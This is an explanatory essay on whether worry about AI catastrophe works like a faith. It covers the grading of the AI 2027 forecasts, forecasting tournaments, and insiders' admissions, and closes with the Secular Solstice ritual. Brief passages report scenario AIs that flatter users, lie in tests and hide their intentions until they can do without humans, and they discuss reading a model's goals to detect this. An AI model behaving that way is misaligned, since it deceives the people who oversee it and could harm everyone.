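The scenario predicted that its runaway year would start 21 months after publication and end 33 months after. At 65% of the predicted pace, these become about 32 and 51 months, so the runaway period would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's writers expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

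Some of the scenario's forecasts clearly missed. It predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were on schedule compared with a typical run of the scenario's model, but a third behind compared with a graph that was drawn incorrectly and shared.

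In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. By then they had dropped some older predictions from the average, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The scenario's chapter on China looked wrong, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. A survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before, so they wondered whether they had picked a bad measure. A reader answered that they were judging from the kind of people they meet, and that the survey deserved more trust. Someone on the project agreed that people should trust the chosen measure over the team's impressions.

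The authors have a lot of freedom in choosing the measures and how to average them. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a very low score for how much AI speeds up research came mostly from a lower estimate of the starting point, not from slower growth. That explanation is reasonable, but an outside grader with no stake in the result would be more convincing. The authors do deserve credit for writing a scenario precise enough to grade.

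Since August, the forecasts have described when AI would arrive if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier versions were unclear about this, so the change makes the forecasts clearer, but it also makes them harder to prove wrong. If advanced AI comes late and governments have slowed it down, someone will have to decide how much of the delay was political. The August update was still the latest timelines forecast on the AI Futures Project's list of posts in late November.

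### Specialists against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was a fairer contest because it set the questions in advance and included people who weren't worried. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They answered dozens of short-term forecasting questions, estimated the chance of disaster by 2100, explained their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others.

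The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists estimates of AI-caused extinction at 3% for specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters.

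The specialists' 3% forecast partly reflects the movement's own opinion, because about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Dropout may have increased the movement's influence on the forecast. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the specialists left before the end, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

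Another reader noticed a more worrying result from a separate survey of the public. When the researchers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude, equivalent to a drop from 1% to 1 in 100 million. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less vulnerable to it. Until someone tests this, both the low and the high figures deserve some suspicion.

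The two groups' similar overall accuracy on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025 hides a difference about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
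| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was only two to four times likelier on the specialists' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the combined outcome about 65 times likelier on the specialists' forecasts. They aren't independent, because one mistake about the speed of AI would throw off all four answers.

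The specialists may also have forecast AI well by luck, if they tend to expect every technology to advance quickly. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The specialists also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than the superforecasters did.

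These results don't show who is right about extinction. The institute divided the participants into quarters by the accuracy of their short-term forecasts and has so far found no consistent relationship between accuracy and views on long-term risk.

### How fast the trend is moving

Forecasters outside the rationalist community have revised their views too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026. Since the previous summer, both groups had raised their estimates of the impact AI will have by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. If that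 happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These dates are about twenty years later than Kokotajlo's, though the definitions differ. The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it may be too cautious. The median expert and the median superforecaster predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks about three and a half hours long 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

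In the AI Futures Project's April update, the forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from about 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Doubling every 4 months multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, compared with about 4.5 at the earlier rate. In November 2026, METR reported that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

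This helps the reputation of people who predicted fast progress, including Kokotajlo, and is evidence against the charge that they held their expectations on faith. But a trend in the length of software tasks can't show what a very capable AI would want, so it supports these forecasters only on capability.

### What would make the danger look smaller

If the movement were a faith, it would protect its belief about the chance of catastrophe, and hardly anyone has scored that belief. For 2026 the AI Futures Project promised to track AI's effect on research speed, company revenues and valuations, time horizons and other benchmarks, all of which concern how fast AI is improving. The project writes a detailed story, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track and then adjusts the forecast to be faster or slower. In principle it could find that events had gone "in a different direction entirely",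 but it has not stated what result would make it consider AI takeover less likely.

The scenario did include some predictions about safety. It predicted that in 2025 models would flatter their users and sometimes lie in staged tests, but that there would be no more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The graders listed the "MechaHitler" episode, in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample. Neither the scenario nor the graders quantified how much this prediction or its possible failure should change anyone's fear of extinction.

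The worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did better than most by naming in advance questions whose answers would lower their estimates. When the 2022 tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030, the researchers will check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction.

The difficulty goes deeper than reluctance to be tested. Lifland says that the AIs in the scenario are "not in a rush" and wait until they can survive without people before killing them. If dangerous AI would behave well for years, years of good behaviour should reassure nobody very much. Say, with invented numbers, that a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks that a safe AI would pass ten years without a serious incident 95% of the time and a dangerous one 80% of the time. After ten quiet years, the estimate should be

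0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

The believer has applied Bayes' rule correctly and barely changed their mind. A critic will see a prophecy that explains away its own failure, and will have a point, but a careful person worried about a spy who is biding his time would reason the same way.

The two could still agree on a test that a dangerous AI couldn't pass by behaving well until later. AI 2027 suggests one when it says that researchers would have to look inside a model and read its goals to know conclusively whether it is honest. Suppose a method for doing this passed 90% of safe AIs but only 10% of dangerous ones. A pass would then lower the same person's estimate that the AI is dangerous from 20% to about 3%. No such method is reliable enough yet, but believers could already write down what it would have to find and how far their estimates would fall.

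## Insiders who admit religious motives, and the use of ritual

No measurement can yet settle how dangerous AI is, so people's wishes and fears can influence their judgment of it. Several insiders have said this happened to them or their colleagues. Others think the community should borrow openly from religion, and hundreds of members now meet each winter for a ceremony with songs, speeches and a choir.

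### Yudkowsky's faith in intelligence

When Yudkowsky tried as a boy to argue against his parents' Orthodox Judaism, they told him that logic has limits and that experience would show him Judaism was true. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls deciding that anyone who played down intelligence didn't understand it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. He later called this a happy death spiral, meaning admiration that feeds on itself, which he had warned readers about a year before he wrote this. It led him to believe pleasant falsehoods about intelligence, such as that the speed of light would surely be no barrier to a superintelligence. A more dangerous one was that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral. When someone objected that being clever has nothing to do with being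 good, he dismissed the objection as denial.

His early writings support his account. In "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), he argued that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, and that any later problems were not ours to solve. Someone who believes this has no reason to work on making AI safe. In "The Singularitarian Principles" (2000), he insisted that the Singularity was a secular, non-mystical event. So he sincerely denied the religious charge while he still held the beliefs he later blamed on the spiral, which is a good reason not to put much weight on sincere denials.

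The young Yudkowsky also took precautions against acting like the villains he knew from science fiction. He called himself stupid too, never claimed moral superiority and refused to imagine a new world order with himself on top. These habits protected him from looking like a cult leader, but they did not correct the false belief.

One reader joked about a cow that thinks superintelligence must imply supermorality as the bolt enters its brain. Yudkowsky answered that remarks like this had taught his younger self to associate objections to that idea with bad analogies. Another reader defended the analogy because humans are superintelligent by a cow's standards and do eat cows. The exchange suggests that a spiral can survive criticism when the critics' arguments sound silly, because the believer beats them easily and never constructs a better version.

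Yudkowsky writes in a postscript to *My Childhood Death Spiral* that he still regards intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds". His fear of AI depends on this belief, because a superhuman AI is much less dangerous if intelligence is less powerful than he thinks. He stopped believing that such an AI would be kind, but still believed that it would be able to do almost anything, which Robin Hanson was disputing with him that same year. He could fairly reply that human intelligence has already transformed the planet, and that some beliefs held during a death spiral may be true. But anyone who has admitted to overrating intelligence should check any remaining belief in its power especially carefully.

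### Millennial habits and convenient dates

Also in 2008, the sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes asked everyone who thinks about the end of the world to look for similar biases in their own thinking. His chapter, "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats", appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* alongside Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases. Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one. Hughes finds it in religions from Europe to China, and also in revolutionary socialism and fascism, so atheists can have these biases too. He wanted people to notice them so that they could judge real dangers better and take sensible precautions.

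The pattern fits almost anyone who expects a great change, so it is weak evidence against any particular forecast. But Hughes offered it mainly so that forecasters could look for it in themselves.

Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI by then, made a more specific accusation in a 2019 essay that called short AI timelines a scam. A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, and Taylor thought that several pressures made forecasts too early:

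- **Money:** Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The Human Brain Project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, though many people already considered it a failure by 2013.
- **Fear of rivals:** Governments and companies spend more when they think somebody else is ahead. Taylor compared this to the "missile gap", the false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States.
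- **Secrecy:** Outsiders can't check the reasoning of people who say that explaining their short timelines would be dangerous.

Several readers objected to the word "scam" because none of these pressures requires anyone to lie. Scott Alexander replied that one could write an equally convincing essay about a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Other readers listed pressures in the opposite direction. For instance, researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding wanted to sound respectably sceptical, and famous scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, were then saying that human-level AI was far away.

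Taylor had written that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. This was candid, and it is the right order in which to reason, because a theory about why people believe something is useful only after one has found their reasons weak. But it means her essay could persuade only people who already shared her technical judgement, and that judgement looks worse now. One participant in the discussion said six years later that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects, and that its promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated it. The incentives Taylor described were probably real, but they happened to push people towards the truth.

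### Fear as a drug

Valentine, who co-founded CFAR in 2012, had spent about a decade trying to save the world by then. He says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In November 2022 he published an essay on LessWrong for readers who wanted a way out of what he called a game. In his account, the game works roughly like this:

1. A person carries some pain or fear that has nothing to do with AI and that they can't bear to feel.
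2. Thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from it, since a huge external danger seems to explain why their body is alarmed.
3. The thinking turns up more frightening ideas, which keep the body alarmed, so they think harder.
4. Their alarm spreads to the people around them, whose alarm then seems to confirm it.

Valentine stressed that AI might really be dangerous. He also said that if your heart is pounding but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not seeing your situation accurately. His remedy is to repeatedly notice the frightening thought, pause and pay attention to the body before trying to do anything about AI.

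One reader wrote that the advice would have helped them tremendously in the past, and that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another quoted Anna Salamon, also a founder of CFAR, who had talked to a few hundred people as they came to take the Singularity seriously. She guessed that the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. In one of her examples, a person can no longer buy a hot cocoa without wondering whether it shows that they don't care about the world.

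Other readers said they felt nothing of the sort and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. They accused Valentine of assuming that everyone else's mind works like his. Someone also offered a counterexample to his test, in which a person is locked in a room without water, behind a door with a five-digit code. Trying all 100,000 codes at one per second would take nearly 28 hours, so survival depends on acting even though no particular minute matters. A defender of Valentine answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help in that room either.

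The most damaging objection was that Valentine had made his theory hard to refute. When readers wanted to know what to do about the real AI problem, he told them that their need for an answer came from the addiction. One critic pointed out that somebody could say the same to a Red Sox fan. Readers also suggested tests that would be more informative than arguing, such as asking people which of a dozen signs of the "game" they recognise, or giving a frightened group and a calm group the same research problem.

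For outsiders who rely on experts' warnings, it matters how many of the experts resemble Valentine's former self. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert who follows the evidence warns of catastrophe 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, and that an expert who needs the fear always warns. If a fraction *n* of experts need it, the likelihood ratio of a single warning is

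(*n* + 0.8(1 − *n*)) / (*n* + 0.2(1 − *n*))

This ratio is 4 if nobody needs the fear, about 2.1 if a quarter do, and 1.5 if half do. Admissions like Valentine's are therefore a reason to give the warnings less weight, but not to think them false.

### Deep atheism

In January 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was then working on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, described a spiritual attitude behind much of the worry, and behind Yudkowsky's in particular. He calls it "deep atheism". An ordinary atheist has stopped trusting God, but a deep atheist also withdraws that kind of trust from nature, traditions, teachers, parents and finally intelligence itself. Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind this:

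- If a good God made the world, whatever exists must be good at some level, even if we can't see how. Without such a God, there is no reason to expect this.
- Yudkowsky thinks that good futures are as rare among possible futures as sandcastles are among the shapes that sand takes in a shaken box. Without evidence, nobody should expect to get one.
- Intelligence helps a mind get what it wants, but doesn't tell it what to want. A brilliant machine with the wrong goals would skilfully steer the future towards something worthless.

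As a teenager, Yudkowsky trusted intelligence to be good, much as his parents trusted God. Carlsmith therefore sees Yudkowsky's turn to fearing AI as a second loss of faith.

Carlsmith takes the feelings behind this attitude seriously and shares some of them. When he talks to people who aren't worried about AI, he sometimes feels himself release a tension he hadn't noticed. He thinks Yudkowsky's most powerful writing confronts death directly, as it did after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. Yudkowsky wrote then that he would burn down God's throne if there were a God, but since there isn't, he was angry at the way things are.

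Carlsmith rejects Yudkowsky's idea that people start growing as rationalists only after they lose their basic trust in the sanity of those around them. He argues that evidence should decide how far to trust one's parents or institutions, and that someone who looks honestly might find they deserve trust. Constant vigilance also takes a lot of effort, he says, and the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify it. Carlsmith adds that one way to have nobody above you is to put everyone else below you, and he doubts that this is "the rationality talking".

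He also points out that the sandcastle argument depends on what a person values. Someone who wants only an absence of suffering should be content with a random box of sand. A starting assumption should also give way quickly to evidence, as it does when you look in a particular box and find a castle.

Deep atheism doesn't fit the theory that people believe in AI doom for comfort, because deep atheists are suspicious of comforting beliefs. But they may have the opposite bias. People hurt by trusting too much may demand far too much evidence before trusting anything again, and may think of this as rigour. A worried researcher can answer that the argument about goals is sound whatever Yudkowsky's childhood was like. Some philosophers think any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths, but Carlsmith observes that few of them would rely on this instead of training AI to behave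 well.

### Borrowing from churches

Members who build rituals accept part of the comparison with religion and try to learn from religious practice. Yudkowsky argued for borrowing from religion in two 2009 essays on LessWrong. In "Can Humanism Match Religion's Output?" he wrote that anyone organising relief after a tidal wave would do far better to ask the Pope to mobilise Catholics than to ask Richard Dawkins to mobilise atheists. In "Church vs. Taskforce" he argued that churches provide fellowship almost as a by-product, so a group that aimed at fellowship directly and organised itself around useful work might do better.

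Raymond Arnold, a web developer who was raised partly as a Catholic, wanted to borrow ceremony as well. In December 2011 he and 19 friends gathered in a New York apartment lit by oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers to try out a new holiday, Secular Solstice. When he described it on LessWrong, some readers were afraid that he was meddling with forces he didn't understand. In "The Value (and Danger) of Ritual" he called this fear reasonable, but he thought ritual was worth having because it is fun and can move people deeply. The danger for a community that cares about evidence is that singing a claim in the dark with friends makes it feel truer without providing any evidence for it.

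Some former insiders think that doing without such things is also dangerous. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* quotes Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee who became a Catholic, on the rationalists' use of the word "pica", a compulsion to eat dirt or other things that aren't food, often a sign of a missing nutrient. When people are drawn to something strange, she suggests asking what they are hungry for. Tyler Alterman, formerly of the Centre for Effective Altruism, compares his time there to a "vitamin deficiency". He treated close friendship and creative work as necessary sacrifices until depression and a stress-related illness left him unable to work.

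If people will look for ritual anyway, an open ceremony once a year may be safer than leaving them to find something worse. But nobody has tested this, and Leverage Research is evidence against it, because its members had plenty of rituals and used them to fight one another.

### A ceremony about extinction

On 6 December 2025, nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley theatre for the Bay Area Secular Solstice, according to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*. The event had a live band and the 28-person Bayesian Choir, and its guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research. Smaller gatherings are now held in several American states and in countries including Britain, New Zealand and Russia, but the solstice has not become the mainstream holiday for atheists that Arnold early on hoped for.

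Solstices move from light to darkness and back to light. This one began with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", and the chandeliers dimmed as the songs and speeches grew more sombre. At the darkest point, Arnold told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it," and said this might be the last Solstice. Defiant songs followed as the lights came up. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of nuclear war, rewritten to be about AI. Yudkowsky said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The evening ended with a song about humans leaving a dying sun thousands of years from now.

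Arnold has earnestly called himself a "village priest", and one LessWrong user thought Solstice was more like a church service than anything else they had seen outside a church. These resemblances matter less than what the ceremony's darkness stands for. Carlsmith went to his first Solstice shortly after Donald Trump's 2016 election and was grateful that the speakers said things might not be OK and that they didn't know. At a New York Solstice in 2018, the reporter for The New Atlantis was invited to think about the finality of death and the non-existence of God while the organisers put out candles one by one. Hardly any rationalist doubts that death is final or that God does not exist, but participants in the 2025 ceremony disagree about the forecast of AI catastrophe it was built around. Duncan reports that Arnold put the chance of catastrophe above 50%, while Anna Tchetchetkine, a director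 of the choir, found doom plausible but was "not as doomy as Ray".

A ritual built on a disputed forecast is awkward for doubters, who can sing along, sit quietly among friends who are crying, or stay at home. If enough of them stay at home, the people who attend will be more convinced than the community as a whole, an effect known as evaporative cooling. The 2018 ceremony in New York also told people what to support, presenting scientific projects to prolong life or end death as the only hope. Churches likewise ask for donations during services because people are more generous when they are moved.

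Arnold took precautions. He warned readers days beforehand that the evening would deal directly with human extinction, and he kept the return to light. Afterwards people could gather around a firepit to recover, and the organisers collected feedback. A small minority felt "alienated" or "annoyed", Arnold told Religion News Service, while others found the evening moving or even healing. Amanda Luce, who attended, had worried that an event about AI would exclude newcomers. Afterwards she felt that the service had been for "the AI Doomers", people like her, and that this was sometimes all right. Her worry was still reasonable, since a newcomer who isn't a doomer would presumably have felt differently.

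In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, Heninger (2024) discusses the 2023 ceremony from an unusual position, since he lives in a rationalist group house, works in an AI safety office and goes to church every week. He criticised the ceremony's overarching story but did not expect to change it, and asked only for modest improvements. Some members object to Solstice in any form. One reader replied to Heninger that they saw no point in a secular solstice at all, and that hostility to religion was a feature of the community rather than a fault. The reader also described rejection of faith as an unofficial test for full membership.

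### What a confession is worth

Admitting to a religious motive usually hurts an insider, because critics will quote the admission for years. But it can also lead people to trust the insider more. Churches have long invited reformed sinners to testify, and the testimony makes listeners more confident in what the sinner believes now. It therefore helps to know what each of these insiders changed, and when.

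| Who | What they admitted | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A happy death spiral about intelligence | Had stopped assuming that superhuman AI would be good years earlier |
| Taylor, 2019 | Colleagues' incentives to give early dates | Had already left MIRI |
| Valentine, 2022 | Using fear of doom as a drug | Left CFAR in 2018 and tried to give up the fear in 2020 |
| Carlsmith, 2024 | A spiritual attitude behind the worry, partly his own | Moved to Anthropic in late 2025 and still works on AI risk |
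| Arnold, 2025 | AI pessimism would be unhealthy as a regular theme | Said that later Solstices should not centre on it |

Yudkowsky, Taylor and Valentine had all made their changes before they wrote. People often understand a mistake only after they have stopped making it, but the timing means that their admissions look harder to make than they were. Yudkowsky's is the closest to a testimony. He later put the essay in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017), a collection that uses his own history to teach readers how irrational belief works. Readers may well come away more inclined to trust him about AI, whereas Ben Garfinkel took Yudkowsky's early errors as a reason to trust him less.

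Valentine gave up more, including his place in an organisation he had helped to found and the belief that he was saving the world. He also found a replacement, which he describes as something like a fusion of game theory and Buddhist Tantra. People who adopt new beliefs tend to judge their old ones harshly, so his account of LessWrong needs checking as much as anyone's.

None of these confessions came with a lower estimate of the danger. People who discover their own bias ought to say how much it has affected their estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and suspects that the wish for an important mission has doubled their odds, should halve those odds, lowering the chance to about 11%. Eli Lifland made this kind of correction in 2021 when he gave less weight to short timelines.

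Arnold's promise is the easiest for an outsider to check, because the organisers streamed the 2025 ceremony online. Anyone can compare it with later ceremonies to see whether extinction still takes up the dark part of the evening.
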